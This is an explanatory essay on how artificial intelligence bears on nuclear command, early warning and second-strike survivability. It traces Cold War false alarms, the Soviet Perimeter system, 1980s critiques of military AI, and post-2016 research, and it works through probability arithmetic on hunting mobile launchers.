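# Nuclear weapons and artificial intelligence as a security topic: its rise and the evidence behind it

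## What is meant by the nuclear-AI nexus?

The nuclear-AI nexus is the ways in which artificial intelligence (AI) affects nuclear weapons and their use, control or spread. Nine states have nuclear weapons. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 (NPT) recognises five of them as nuclear-weapon states: the United States, Russia, China, France and the United Kingdom. India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea hold theirs outside the treaty. Every part of a nuclear arsenal relies on computers, and much of the debate is about which of the computers' tasks AI should take over. The rest is about how AI elsewhere, such as in an opponent's drones or submarine-hunting sensors, affects the balance between these states.

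### Deterrence and launch on warning

Deterrence is the attempt to prevent an attack by ensuring that the attacker would suffer unacceptable damage in return. It works only if the victim could still retaliate after a first strike, which strategists call second-strike capability. Submarines provide this capability by hiding in the ocean, mobile launchers by moving around, and bombers by taking off before they are hit, but missiles in fixed silos can do none of these things.

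Su, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus*, define strategic stability as the absence of any incentive to use nuclear weapons first or to build up a nuclear force. A state that doubts its second-strike capability is tempted to do both.

A state with vulnerable silos can plan to launch on warning, which means firing its missiles after it detects an attack but before the warheads land. The alternative is to "ride out" the attack and retaliate with whatever survives. US officials prefer the term "launch under attack", meaning a launch after several independent sensors have confirmed the attack. Su and colleagues find this term misleading because the missiles would still leave before anything had exploded. No rule obliges a US president to use the option, and the Biden administration confirmed in 2022 that presidents need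 not rely on it (Dumbacher, *Who Can Start a Nuclear War?*).

The danger of launch on warning is that the warning may be false, as a Soviet one was in 1983, and the launch would then start a nuclear war. According to the US Congressional Research Service, critics argue that removing the option would make a president wait for better information. Defenders reply that a president can wait anyway, and that nobody would interpret an ambiguous signal as an all-out surprise attack. That reply depends on how a few people would interpret what they see on their screens within minutes, and those screens are one place where AI might be used.

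### From sensor to launch crew

Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) means the people, sensors, networks and procedures by which a state detects an attack, decides how to respond, and sends orders to its nuclear forces. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025) cites an estimate that NC3 in the United States comprises some 250 separate systems. Cortino and Murphy (2026), in *The United States' Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations*, describe its governing requirement as "always/never". The forces must always be able to carry out a president's order, and no weapon may ever go off by accident or without such an order. These requirements conflict, because any safeguard against an unauthorised launch might also block an authorised one.

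The American procedure is the best documented. In *The U.S. Nuclear Launch Decision Process* (2019), Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer, reconstructs it minute by minute for a Russian missile attack, starting when the missiles leave the ground.

Within about a minute of a launch, infrared satellites pick up the heat of the rocket engines, which burn for four to seven minutes. The data go straight to warning teams at several sites, mainly the North American Aerospace Defense Command in Colorado, the Pentagon, and Strategic Command in Nebraska, which is responsible for US nuclear forces. By minute four, the teams must state how confident they are that missiles are heading for North America.

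If their confidence is medium or high, the president joins an emergency conference between minutes four and nine, with whichever advisers the staff can reach. The head of Strategic Command then has about one minute to explain the threat, the possible responses and their consequences. The responses come from a book of prepared strike plans that a military aide always carries near the president. Planners can also draw up a new option during a crisis, but they only have time for a small one, and lawyers still have to review it, according to *All the King's Weapons* (Knight-Boyle, 2025).

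Ground radars do not detect the missiles until somewhere between minutes ten and fifteen. They rely on different physics from the satellites, so a single fault should not cause false readings in both. Saltini, Mishra and Reiner (2025), in *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications (NC3)*, write that the US system raises an alert only when two independent kinds of sensor agree. This is hard to reconcile with Blair's schedule, in which the president is on the call before any radar detection. Knight-Boyle also notes that a president might order a launch before radar data arrives.

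In Blair's timeline, the president deliberates from about minute 10 to minute 17, then tells the Pentagon war room which option to execute and proves his or her identity with a code. The war room turns the choice into a coded order of about 150 characters and sends it out by minute 20. Launch crews check its codes against those in their own safes, set the targets and unlock the missiles. The silo-based missiles leave between minutes 22 and 27, just as the first Russian warheads begin to land. Submarines start firing about ten minutes later.

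Seven minutes is one of several estimates of how long the president would have to decide. The Congressional Research Service cites analysts who put it at less than ten, while Lewis, in *Is Launch Under Attack Feasible?*, allows two or three at best. All of them assume the missiles take half an hour to arrive, but they differ over how much of that time detection, checking and launching would use up. Outsiders cannot tell which estimate is right because the real timings are secret. Missiles from submarines close to the coast could arrive in half the time, and on Blair's schedule the president would still be deliberating when they landed.

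Other states authorise nuclear use differently. In India, a political council authorises it and an executive council advises the political council. Distances between adversaries vary even more. During the fighting of May 2025, India fired BrahMos cruise missiles at Pakistani air bases, and an adviser to Pakistan's prime minister later said that his country had 30 to 45 seconds to judge whether an incoming missile carried a nuclear warhead. Su and colleagues think this gives Pakistan a strong incentive to automate more. But so short an interval is an equally good reason to think that no software could make it long enough for a considered decision.

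### Three things called AI

Much of the confusion in this debate comes from the word "AI", which covers three kinds of software. Vladislav Chernavskikh distinguishes them in *Nuclear Weapons and Artificial Intelligence*, a 2024 background paper for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI).

Rule-based automation follows instructions that programmers wrote, such as raising an alert if a heat signal passes a set level and moves along a certain kind of path. Both superpowers built such software into their nuclear systems during the Cold War. It is fast and consistent, and an engineer can trace an error back to a rule. It performs poorly in situations that its programmers did not foresee.

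Machine learning is software whose behaviour is fitted to data. In training, an algorithm adjusts a large number of numerical values, called parameters, until the model's outputs match the examples. The trained model then applies those values to new inputs. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (Lin, 2025) describes three limitations that matter for nuclear use. People generally cannot translate the parameters into intelligible rules. The model captures correlations but not causes. Training examples are also scarce, because there have been few nuclear crises and no state has ever suffered a nuclear missile attack.

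Lin describes a case from November 1979, when someone loaded a training tape into a working US warning computer. A realistic tape contains the same data that sensors would report in a real attack, so an AI relying on sensor data alone would almost certainly have classified it as real. Someone had to check other information to recognize the false alarm. This is a good point, but it applies equally to rule-based software.

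Large language models (LLMs), such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, are machine-learning systems trained on text to produce text. They are based on the transformer, a design Google introduced in 2017 that made it practical to train very large models on very large amounts of data. Developers can then adapt such a model to a specialised field with far less data. In a nuclear setting, an LLM would be better suited to summarising intelligence or drafting options than to spotting a rocket plume.

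These differences matter for any general claim about AI and nuclear weapons. Mishra and Reiner, in *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control & Communications*, write that automation and AI have been integral to nuclear operations for decades, and they distinguish newer, "novel" models from these older systems. Their claim about past decades is true of rule-based software, but it isn't evidence that any warning system uses machine learning today. Similarly, a chatbot's behaviour in a simulated war reveals little about a program that sorts radar echoes.

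### Where software works and where AI could enter

Lin places the possible uses on a scale. At one end is the auto-complete in the word processor of an officer writing a report, which is AI inside a nuclear organisation and troubles nobody. At the other is the decision to launch, which no serious proposal would hand to a machine. The contested uses lie between. Saltini and colleagues describe most of them, and Lin adds maintenance and the routing of cruise missiles:

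| Task | Software already at work | Where machine learning could enter |
|---|---|---|
| Warning | Automatic alerts when heat or trajectory data cross a preset threshold | Combining sensors faster; telling warheads from decoys and launches from noise |
| Intelligence | Checks of missile tracks against databases | Sorting large volumes of images and intercepts; noticing changes in an opponent's behaviour |
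| Targeting | Trajectory calculation and launch planning with fixed flight profiles | Re-ranking targets as new intelligence arrives; choosing routes for cruise missiles |
| Decision support | Calculation of impact points and time left; display of options | Forecasts and recommended courses of action |
| Communications | Automatic composition of the coded order once a person has decided | Finding a path for messages when links are jammed or destroyed |
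| Maintenance | Automatic reports on the readiness of forces | Predicting which parts are about to fail |

The right-hand column is mostly inferred. Saltini and colleagues acknowledge that much of NC3 is classified and that they relied on inference. For example, they expect AI in a future version of a naval data link, although its manufacturer does not mention AI. Dumbacher, who worked on this policy in the US government, is more cautious. She says most of the current upgrades replace analogue equipment with digital, and the likely exceptions are planning, intelligence and early warning.

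### The human and the loop

A human is in the loop when a system cannot take a given action until a person approves it. A human is on the loop when the system acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it. These are the common meanings, but Su and colleagues stress that states have not agreed on them. Cortino and Murphy explain "in the loop" in moral terms, as the principle that a human is the responsible decision-maker on lethal force.

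Even the stricter arrangement guarantees less than it seems to. Lin imagines a fully automated chain that turns raw satellite and radar data into a confident recommendation to the national leader. A human is still in the loop because the leader decides, but the leader knows only what the machine has supplied about the attack. On Blair's timeline, approval comes at minute seventeen, after everything that could inform it has happened.

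Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output over other evidence or one's own judgement, makes this worse. Several governments have promised to keep humans in control of nuclear use, but it is unclear whether those promises cover only the launch decision or also the assessment of warnings and the choice of targets.

### Five strands under one name

Writers on the nexus have at least five different subjects in mind.

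- AI inside NC3, which is the matter of the table above.
- AI that finds an opponent's forces. Better sensors and better analysis might locate submarines or mobile launchers, and a state that fears for its second-strike capability may build more weapons or adopt launch on warning.
- AI in conventional and cyber weapons that threaten nuclear forces. Su and colleagues report that AI-guided Ukrainian drones damaged Russian early-warning radars and strategic bombers in 2024 and 2025, so this is open to states with no nuclear weapons. Many satellites and command posts serve conventional and nuclear missions alike, and an attack meant for one can look like an attack on the other.
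- AI that helps someone build a weapon. Lackner and Kara (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Security Governance*, note that AI developers have discussed this less than the biological equivalent. For a terrorist group the main obstacle is access to nuclear material, which no model can supply, so they direct attention to the security of the facilities that hold it.
- AI used for verification, meaning software that searches satellite images or sensor records for signs that a state is breaking an arms control agreement. Verifying limits on AI itself is another matter, and Lin thinks it close to hopeless, because satellites cannot see code and a state could easily disguise what a program is for.

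The security debate is mostly about the first three, and above all about AI inside NC3. Su and colleagues organise their risk assessment around these three, and the Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025) includes NC3 and the nuclear balance among its three categories. Governments have focused more narrowly on human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Ranking these topics by danger rather than attention could well give a different order. For example, an AI that locates submarines may operate outside any command system, so a promise to keep a human in the loop would not address the risk it poses.

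Two other uses of the phrase cause confusion. The first concerns electricity. Technology companies want nuclear reactors to power their data centres, and headlines about "AI and nuclear" often mean this. This use partly overlaps with the security one. *The nuclear–AI nexus* (2026), a February briefing by the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, applied the term to all three pillars of the NPT, which include the peaceful use of nuclear energy. The second use is an analogy that treats AI as the new bomb, a technology so dangerous that it needs its own treaties and inspectors. Whether that analogy holds is a separate question from whether AI affects nuclear weapons.

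## Why did the subject stay with specialists until the 2010s?

Armed forces have used computers to watch for nuclear attack since the 1950s. Newspapers reported some of the worst errors within days, so the public knew about the general danger of a computer mistake. People rarely heard about the narrower question of how much of the work artificial intelligence should take over. A few computer scientists and arms control researchers argued about this in the 1980s, but the argument largely ended soon afterwards.

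### Computers join the watch

The US Air Force built the first big system, the Semi-Automatic Ground Environment (SAGE), to direct air defences against Soviet bombers. John Borrie explains in his chapter of Boulanin's *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Strategic Stability and Nuclear Risk* (2019) that SAGE lost its main purpose when the Soviet Union deployed intercontinental missiles, which fly mostly above the atmosphere and are hard to shoot down. From then on, the computers were used mainly to report an attack early enough for a president to respond.

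By the early 1960s, radars gave about 15 minutes' warning. Infrared satellites later extended this to 25–30 minutes. In 1972 the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD) began linking its sensors into one computer network, according to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), a collection of declassified documents with commentary.

An early false alarm became a standard example. On 5 October 1960 the warning system reported a massive Soviet missile attack with 99.9 per cent certainty, because a radar in Greenland had picked up the rising moon. In *Computer System Reliability and Nuclear War*, the computer scientist Alan Borning (1987) pointed out that the designers had not considered the moon when they specified the system, so the error occurred even though no part had broken.

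Borrie compares the arrangement to a dumb-bell. One weight is detection and the other is the transmission and execution of orders. Both superpowers automated much of each. The bar between them is assessment and decision, which they left to people. He worries that this human role will shrink until detection leads directly to the transmission and execution of orders.

### The false alarms of 1979, 1980 and 1983

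On 9 November 1979, screens in Colorado, in Nebraska and at the Pentagon falsely showed a mass Soviet attack. Software that simulated an attack to test NORAD's computers had somehow passed into the live warning display. The National Security Archive considers the usual explanation, that someone loaded a training tape by mistake, a distortion. NORAD's commander later acknowledged that nobody could reproduce the exact fault.

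In a memo to President Carter, the defence secretary, Harold Brown, explained what had stopped the false alarm. The memo is attached to *NORAD False Alarm* (1979), a note by William Odom, a White House military aide. Officers in Nebraska and at the Pentagon received data directly from the sensors as well as from NORAD, and they noticed contradictions within a minute. The display showed more than 200 submarine-launched missiles, but the radars detected none and the satellites were not reporting those launches. The officers dismissed the warning in under six minutes. By then ten fighters and the president's airborne command post had taken off, though the president was not on board.

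Accounts differ on how far the alert spread. Brown told Carter that no US nuclear forces had gone on higher alert. According to PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age*, missile crews received preliminary launch warnings and bomber crews manned their aircraft.

Brown's memo also complicates Lin's argument that an AI relying on sensor data alone would have mistaken the test for a real attack, because the evidence against an attack was itself sensor data. A program reading the satellites and radars directly would have received the same evidence as the officers, but one reading only NORAD's processed output would not have.

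The next alarm came on 3 June 1980, at 1:26 in the morning in Nebraska, where Strategic Air Command controlled US bombers and land-based missiles. The command's display showed two submarine-launched missiles heading for the United States, then more. Its screens cleared and then showed land-based missiles, while the Pentagon's showed submarine-launched ones. About 100 B-52 crews received orders to start their engines, and an airborne command post took off in Hawaii. Senior duty officers conferred and cancelled the alert after three minutes and twelve seconds, because the indications followed no logical pattern and NORAD's staff, when asked, had no sign of any missiles.

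The fault was in a 46-cent chip in a computer that relayed NORAD's results to the other command posts. The computer tested the lines by constantly sending messages in the same form as an attack warning, with zeros for the number of missiles. When the chip failed, other digits replaced some of the zeros. The messages lacked the standard checks for transmission errors, which Borning calls "a grave oversight". The chip was bound to fail eventually, and a better message format would have made the failure harmless.

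NORAD left the equipment unchanged to see whether the error would recur, and three days later it did. The White House memo *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980) records that some bomber crews again started their engines, although this time officers settled the matter without a conference. Brown told Carter that NORAD could not make the suspect circuit fail in tests, and that another malfunction might someday cause another false alert.

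One famous story may describe one of these alarms. Robert Gates, who later became CIA director, wrote that Odom woke Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, at three in the morning to report 250 Soviet missiles, and soon afterwards reported 2,200. Brzezinski was about to call the president when Odom rang again to say that other warning systems showed no launches. The National Security Archive dates the call to 1979 and Borrie to 1980. The time of the call matches the 1980 alarm, but Gates also mentions exercise tapes, which were involved in the 1979 one. Odom's notes from the time, published in 2020, raise doubts about whether the call happened.

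In September 1983, Soviet satellite sensors misidentified sunlight reflected off clouds as the plumes of five American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the lieutenant colonel on duty, doubted the warning because he could not see why the United States would attack with only five missiles and invite massive retaliation.

People judged all three alarms to be false, but on different grounds. The American officers could check the warning against independent sensors. Such redundancy was expensive, and Borrie notes that the Soviet system did not always have it. Petrov therefore relied on a theory of how the United States would begin a war. The theory led him to the right conclusion that night, but it would have misled him if the attack had been a small strike on the Soviet leadership.

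Officials and scholars have disagreed about how close these events came to war. Brown found the 1979 episode reassuring overall, because human judgement had overridden a computer error. Borning, a critic of the system, agreed that the United States was "nowhere near" launching its missiles. Marshall Shulman, a senior State Department adviser, wrote that such alerts were "not a rare occurrence" and that the complacency about them disturbed him. The political scientist Scott Sagan later argued that officials blamed cheap chips and wrong tapes to avoid admitting that the organisation had failed. He also thought the same faults might have had worse results during a crisis or a Soviet missile test.

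Borning shared the worry about crises. Each side could observe some of the other's preparations, so a false alarm in one country might lead the other to raise its alert level, which might lead the first to raise its own again. Pentagon officials said they saw no Soviet reaction in June 1980 but would not promise that a future alarm would cause none.

### Perimeter, or "Dead Hand"

Soviet leaders had a different fear. An American strike might kill them before they could order retaliation, and the missile defence that President Reagan proposed in 1983 might then stop whatever their surviving forces launched. Their answer was a partly automatic system, which by Borrie's account entered service in 1985. In outline it worked as follows:

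1. In a crisis, the leadership sent a preliminary command that enabled the forces to accept a launch order.
2. The system checked seismic, radiation and air-pressure sensors for nuclear explosions on Soviet territory.
3. If it registered explosions, it checked whether communication links to the leadership still worked.
4. If the links were dead, it transferred launch authority to a few duty officers in a deep bunker.
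5. Those officers could fire command rockets, which would broadcast launch orders to missile silos, submarines and bombers.

On this account Perimeter could not start a nuclear war by itself, because the leadership had to activate it and officers had to take the final step. It is less certain how much of a check the officers would have been. Borrie quotes a description of them as "just another cog", people drilled to follow a checklist once its conditions were met. They would also have had no way to consult their superiors.

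The Soviets argued that the system made launch on warning less necessary, because leaders who trusted it to retaliate after their deaths could wait to see whether a warning was real. This is a serious argument, and it would also apply to an AI version. But the Soviet Union did not tell the United States that the system existed, so it could not deter an American attack.

This history is often told with more confidence than the evidence supports. *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025) treats "Dead Hand" and "Perimeter" as two names for one system and cites a single magazine article from 2009 for how it worked. Borrie relies heavily on the same article and on a book by the journalist David Hoffman, so the two accounts don't independently confirm each other. Borrie, however, uses "Perimeter" for the set of command rockets and "Dead Hand" for the wider arrangement that could use them.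 The National Security Archive says the system may have operated into the early 1990s, other accounts say it still operates, and only Russian records could settle the question.

The United States had command rockets too, but it never connected them to automatic sensors, reportedly for fear of an accident. The physicist Richard Garwin came closer than most to recommending something similar. He suggested that if US submarines ever became vulnerable, about 50 land-based missiles should launch on satellite evidence alone. Planners would set the response in advance, and national leaders would only judge whether a massive attack was under way. In 2019, two American analysts did propose a Dead Hand for the United States.

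Garwin calculated that random noise had a negligible chance of imitating a launch code. Borning accepted the arithmetic but thought it misleading, because it left out everything else that could go wrong. For example, a false warning could lead people to send a genuine code. The plan would also have dropped the requirement for two kinds of sensor to agree.

### Artificial intelligence arrives

Explicit work on AI began in the same years. In 1983 the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the Pentagon, announced the Strategic Computing Initiative, with about $600 million for its first five years. Its three military goals were a self-driving vehicle, an assistant for fighter pilots, and a battle management system for an aircraft carrier force. None of these was a nuclear command system, but DARPA's plan named defence against nuclear missiles as an extreme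 case in which "almost complete reliance will have to be placed on automated systems".

The physicist Allan Din examined the programme in a chapter of SIPRI's *World Armaments and Disarmament* (1986). By AI he mainly meant expert systems. These programs combine a knowledge base of facts and rules, which engineers have drawn from human specialists, with an inference engine that applies the rules to new information to reach conclusions. Din expected them to be used in early warning, where they would assess threats and screen out the more obvious false alarms. He also expected them to be used in war planning, where they might replace a fixed list of strikes with rules that a computer could use to work out a response to the attack that had actually occurred.

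Din's main prediction was that "intelligent" machines would take over more and more military decisions and leave humans "in the role of spectators". He thought missile defence was the clearest case because there would be so little time to act. He estimated that Reagan's planned defence would need tens of millions of lines of code, in a program that could run under realistic conditions only once. Supporters of the plan said that even an imperfect defence would discourage a deliberate attack. Din replied that they should then also accept that unreliable software could make an unintentional war more likely.

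At RAND, a research institute that advises the US government, Paul Davis worked on automated wargames in which rule-based programs could replace the human teams playing Washington and Moscow. Officials can play through a crisis only a few times, while a program can replay it repeatedly with one assumption changed each time. But the simulated leaders followed rules the researchers had written, so researchers could use the games to work out what a theory of Soviet behaviour implied, but not to test whether it was true.

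Opposition came from inside the computing profession. Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility, an American association, published a critical assessment of the DARPA programme, and DARPA's director replied to it. Borning developed his own analysis through his work with the association, and it later appeared in a book by Soviet and Western scholars. He based his argument on two problems that better engineering would not remove.

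The first problem was that a specification might not cover everything that could happen. Mathematicians can sometimes prove that a program meets its specification, but even a flawless proof of the 1960 warning software would not have revealed that its specification left out the moon. The second problem was testing. Engineers come to trust a complex system by running it in the conditions it is meant for, and nobody could do that here without putting both superpowers on high alert at once or fighting a nuclear war.

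AI made neither problem easier. An expert system would probably give useful answers only in situations its designers had anticipated, and it would not usually warn users when it had passed its limits. Borning was also uneasy about "data fusion", the automatic merging of many sources into a single picture. During the Suez crisis of 1956, American commanders in Europe received four alarming reports in one night. One described unidentified jets over Turkey, which turned out to be swans. All four reports were wrong or harmless, but together they resembled the start of a Soviet move. As data increased and decision times fell, people would have less chance to check the separate reports behind the combined picture.

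Borning was less persuasive about DARPA's intentions. As evidence that it planned to integrate its new weapons with nuclear war-fighting, he quoted a requirement that some vehicles operate in high radiation, but spacecraft need radiation protection anyway. His overall estimate of the danger was moderate. He thought the main risk of nuclear war came from a combination of international crisis, mutually reinforcing alerts, and human or computer failure, rather than from an isolated computer error.

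In 1987 SIPRI published *Arms and Artificial Intelligence*, which Din edited. Its contributors came from six countries and included three Soviet researchers, who wrote on AI and disarmament. Davis wrote about simulating nuclear strategy, and Herbert Lin, whose 2025 paper describes the possible uses of AI in nuclear forces today, wrote about missile defence software. Other chapters covered more hopeful uses of AI, including verification and Din's program for analysing nuclear arms control.

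### How the old warnings compare with the new

These texts already contain much of the later debate. When Boulanin warned in 2019 that AI systems may fail in situations slightly different from those they were trained for, he was applying Borning's complaint about expert systems to a new technology. Borrie asked whether a human in the loop is still a safeguard if the system leaves no room to reassess, which is close to Din's fear about spectators.

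Machine learning did add new problems besides being harder to inspect. *A Stable Nuclear Future* (Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green, 2019) describes how an adversary can fool a network with crafted inputs or corrupt the data it learns from. It also discusses AI that might locate mobile missiles and submarines. Din had welcomed software that could interpret satellite images because it would help inspectors verify treaties, but the same ability could threaten the weapons that second-strike capability depends on.

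The texts of the 1980s are hard to judge as forecasts. The United States never deployed the space-based defence that was supposed to force the handover to machines, so Din's clearest case never arose. Borning thought an accidental war was unlikely in calm times and more likely in a severe crisis. There have been few such crises since, so the absence of an accidental war does not refute him.

### Why interest faded

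Disappointment with the technology was one reason. Din reported that DARPA's vehicle had to stop every six metres to recalculate its surroundings, and that steady driving at 20 kilometres an hour would need computers about 100 times faster. Expert systems worked in predictable settings but did badly elsewhere. These failures strengthened the critics' argument but also reduced their audience, since few people worry about software that the military would not trust. Nuclear forces were also slow to adopt new computing. In 2016, the US system for sending orders to nuclear forces, in service since 1963, still used floppy disks.

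The end of the Cold War probably mattered more. The dangerous combination Borning described required two hostile superpowers ready to launch within minutes. The missiles remained on alert after 1991, but the hostility subsided and the United States gave up Reagan's plan for a defence in space. The lull in interest is therefore little evidence that anyone had solved the technical problems. Bruce Blair, who had raised concerns about launch on warning in the 1980s, wrote in the early 1990s that warning failures had continued after 1980.

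Secrecy kept evidence from the remaining critics. The Pentagon said it would not have disclosed the American false alarms if they had not leaked to the press. Borning, writing more than three years after Petrov's decision, could not establish whether the Soviet system had ever had a similar failure. Brown's explanation to Carter became fully public only in 2013. The public did not learn of another false alert, on 28 May 1980, until the National Security Archive published documents about it in 2012.

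Even at its peak, the subject had a small audience. There was some wider interest, but it was in computers and command posts rather than AI. Two senators investigated the 1980 alarms, and Virginia Schaefer, in *'Launch On Warning'*, described the "shock and outrage" with which many people reacted to the errors. In the January 1985 issue of Scientific American, Ashton Carter, later a US defence secretary, observed that nuclear command and control had begun to enter public discussion. The work on AI appeared mostly in computing journals and arms control yearbooks, under headings such as "strategic computing" that later researchers had little reason to look up.

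Later researchers seem to have started almost from scratch. SIPRI called its 1987 book "the first attempt" at a broad overview of machine intelligence and international security. In 2019 it described its new project on AI and strategic stability as "a first attempt" at a nuanced analysis. That year Horowitz and colleagues called the subject "understudied", and the exceptions they listed all dated from 2017 or later.

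Some of the ideas survived in neighbouring fields. Specialists in cyber threats kept asking whether the software in nuclear systems could be trusted, but they expected an enemy to search for its flaws. The Nautilus Institute's *An Engineering Perspective on Avoiding Inadvertent Nuclear War* combines this concern with Borning's. It calls for a return to simple, checkable designs and would exclude AI from the most critical nuclear systems because engineers cannot give adequate assurance of its behaviour.

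The vocabulary came from the debate on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human action. Diplomats took up the subject in 2014 under a UN convention that covers only conventional arms. The phrase "meaningful human control" became common there, and researchers in the debate drew on studies of automation bias from aviation and medicine. Several of these researchers later turned to nuclear weapons. Scharre and Horowitz published an introduction to autonomy in weapon systems in February 2015, and nearly five years later they and Velez-Green applied the same concepts to nuclear forces.

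## Which arguments made it a research field after 2016, and do they hold?

Between about 2016 and 2021, this scattered interest became a small research literature with its own workshops and funders. Most of it rested on three arguments. The first was that AI might find the hidden weapons a state needs for retaliation. The second was that AI in early warning might cause false alarms, or prevent them. The third was that new missiles might leave leaders so little time that a machine would have to respond for them. Some of these arguments are better than others, and simple arithmetic helps to show why.

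### The founding studies

By then, machine learning had produced results that outsiders could appreciate, such as the victory of DeepMind's program AlphaGo over the world champion at the board game Go. Russia had also revealed a weapon that seemed to need AI. In November 2015 Russian television lingered on a briefing slide about Status-6, later renamed Poseidon, a nuclear-powered underwater drone with an enormous warhead. In *How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?*, Geist and Lohn (2018) interpreted the drone as a sign that Russian leaders feared their missiles would not survive an American strike and get past American defences, and so wanted a weapon that could find its own way to the coast. In September 2017 President Putin said that the country leading in AI would rule the world. Lohn and Geist (2018) quoted him in *Will Artificial Intelligence Undermine Nuclear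 Stability?*, which presented their study to general readers.

*The New Era of Counterforce* (Lieber and Press, 2017), one of the starting points of the literature, was hardly about AI. Lieber and Press argued that technology was again making "counterforce" attacks possible, meaning attacks that destroy an enemy's nuclear weapons before they can be used. The two political scientists had been making this case for some years, for instance in *The New Era of Nuclear Weapons, Deterrence, and Conflict* (2016). Their main evidence concerned accurate missiles and better sensors. Their own summary, the Belfer Center's *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age*, lists AI among the things that add to the effect, alongside missile defence and cyber operations. They concluded that the United States should improve its counterforce weapons and avoid cutting its arsenal.

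In May and June 2017, RAND held three workshops, with 15 to 19 participants each, on how AI might affect nuclear stability by 2040. Geist and Lohn sorted the opinions they heard into three camps. "Complacents" thought the data were too poor and the problems too complex even for advanced AI. "Alarmists" thought AI would upset the nuclear balance, and many of them wanted to keep it out of nuclear decisions altogether. "Subversionists" thought an enemy could trick whatever AI a state deployed, which might help or harm stability depending on what the AI was for.

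The participants agreed that advanced AI could severely damage strategic stability, but disagreed about how and why. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it may sound, because RAND chose the participants, and Geist and Lohn acknowledge that the AI engineers were probably more interested in AI safety than most of their profession. The complacent view may therefore have been under-represented.

Over two years, SIPRI held workshops in cities from Stockholm to Colombo and published three volumes of essays, on the Euro-Atlantic area, East Asia and South Asia. Boulanin, Saalman and colleagues (2020) drew the results together in *Artificial Intelligence, Strategic Stability and Nuclear Risk* and reviewed the AI plans of every nuclear-armed state except Israel. They had no doubt that these states would adopt AI in their nuclear forces, but expected them to do so slowly. A dominant power that used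 AI to strengthen its forces could undermine a weaker rival's deterrent, while a weaker power that did the same might restore the balance. They found it hard to imagine AI alone setting off a nuclear war, and called any judgement of its net effect "informed speculation".

In December 2019 Horowitz and colleagues still considered the subject neglected, citing only three exceptions: the RAND report, an earlier SIPRI report on autonomous weapons, and a paper by the organisation Technology for Global Security. Their main contribution was to predict that states would be more likely to automate if they expected to lose their weapons or leaders in a first strike, because they may accept accidents as the lesser danger. States that trust their second-strike capability gain little from automation and have good reason to fear accidents.

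The field was small enough for one foundation's funding to matter. The Carnegie Corporation of New York paid for SIPRI's project and helped to fund both Horowitz and colleagues' paper and the book in which Lieber and Press reworked their article. None of these researchers could test their claims on a real nuclear system. They relied on public documents, physical limits, history and one another's judgement. This evidence supports some of their claims much better than others.

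### Could AI find the hidden weapons?

A state can protect its nuclear weapons by hardening them, hiding them or having many of them. Lieber and Press argue that hardening has largely stopped working. They estimate that a warhead from an American submarine had about a 9 per cent chance of destroying a hardened missile silo in 1985 and about a 90 per cent chance in 2017.

If one warhead has a 90 per cent chance of destroying a silo, an attacker can make destruction nearly certain by firing more. Suppose it attacks 200 silos and each warhead succeeds or fails independently. With one warhead per silo, about 20 silos survive on average. With two warheads per silo, the average falls to about two survivors, and with three, the attacker has an 82 per cent chance of destroying every silo. Extra warheads help because silos stay where they are, but they are no help against a launcher that nobody has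 found. The argument about AI is therefore mainly about whether launchers can stay hidden.

In the 1991 Gulf War, the American-led coalition had great difficulty finding Iraq's mobile missiles. Lieber and Press point out that the United States now has better radar satellites, drones and ground sensors, and can send their data to commanders much faster. Machine learning could search those data for launchers faster than any team of analysts could. According to Geist and Lohn, an American project in the late 1980s, the Survivable Adaptive Planning Experiment, had already tried to use expert systems to turn reconnaissance data into target plans, so that B-2 bombers could hunt Soviet mobile missiles.

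To see how good such a search would have to be, suppose a state has 200 mobile launchers. An attacker finds each one with a probability of 0.95, independently of the others, and destroys every launcher it finds. On average, 10 launchers survive. The chance that none survives is 0.95 to the power of 200, or about 1 in 28,500. The table gives the same calculation for a better search and a smaller force.

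| Launchers | Chance of finding each one | Average number that survive | Chance that none survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.95 | 10 | 1 in 28,500 |
| 200 | 0.99 | 2 | 13% |
| 20 | 0.95 | 1 | 36% |
| 20 | 0.99 | 0.2 | 82% |

To have even a 50 per cent chance of catching all 200 launchers, the attacker would need to find each one with a probability of about 0.9965. Raising that probability from 0.80 to 0.95 would still leave a large force almost certain to retaliate. A force of 20 would be much more vulnerable at the same level of technology. The arithmetic also partly supports Lieber and Press's warning about arms reductions. If the probability of finding each launcher is 0.99, cutting the force from 200 launchers to 100 raises the attacker's chance of complete success from 13 to 37 per cent. At 0.95, the same cut leaves that chance below 1 per cent.

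Analysts disagree about whether complete success is the right test. Horowitz and colleagues think it is close to right, because one surviving weapon could destroy a city, and a small chance of that may be enough to deter the attempt. *Deterrence and Arms Control in an Era of Rapid Technological Change*, a chapter from a symposium at Japan's defence research institute (NIDS), places this view at the optimistic end of a range of opinion. A less optimistic strategist would imagine a government that already believes nuclear war is coming. That government would compare two surviving launchers with 200, and might think striking first was less terrible. The calculation does not show whether this government is more realistic than one that a small risk of retaliation would deter.

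The assumption of independence also needs examining, because the same satellites, weather and software affect the whole search. In an extreme case, the search finds every launcher on 95 days out of 100 and none on the other five. The average success rate per launcher is still 0.95, but the chance of catching all 200 rises from 1 in 28,500 to 95 per cent. Correlation can therefore make a disarming strike far more feasible than it would be if detections were independent. But the attacker would also run a one-in-twenty risk of leaving the whole force intact, and might not know when the search had failed, because the software gives no sign of the launchers it misses.

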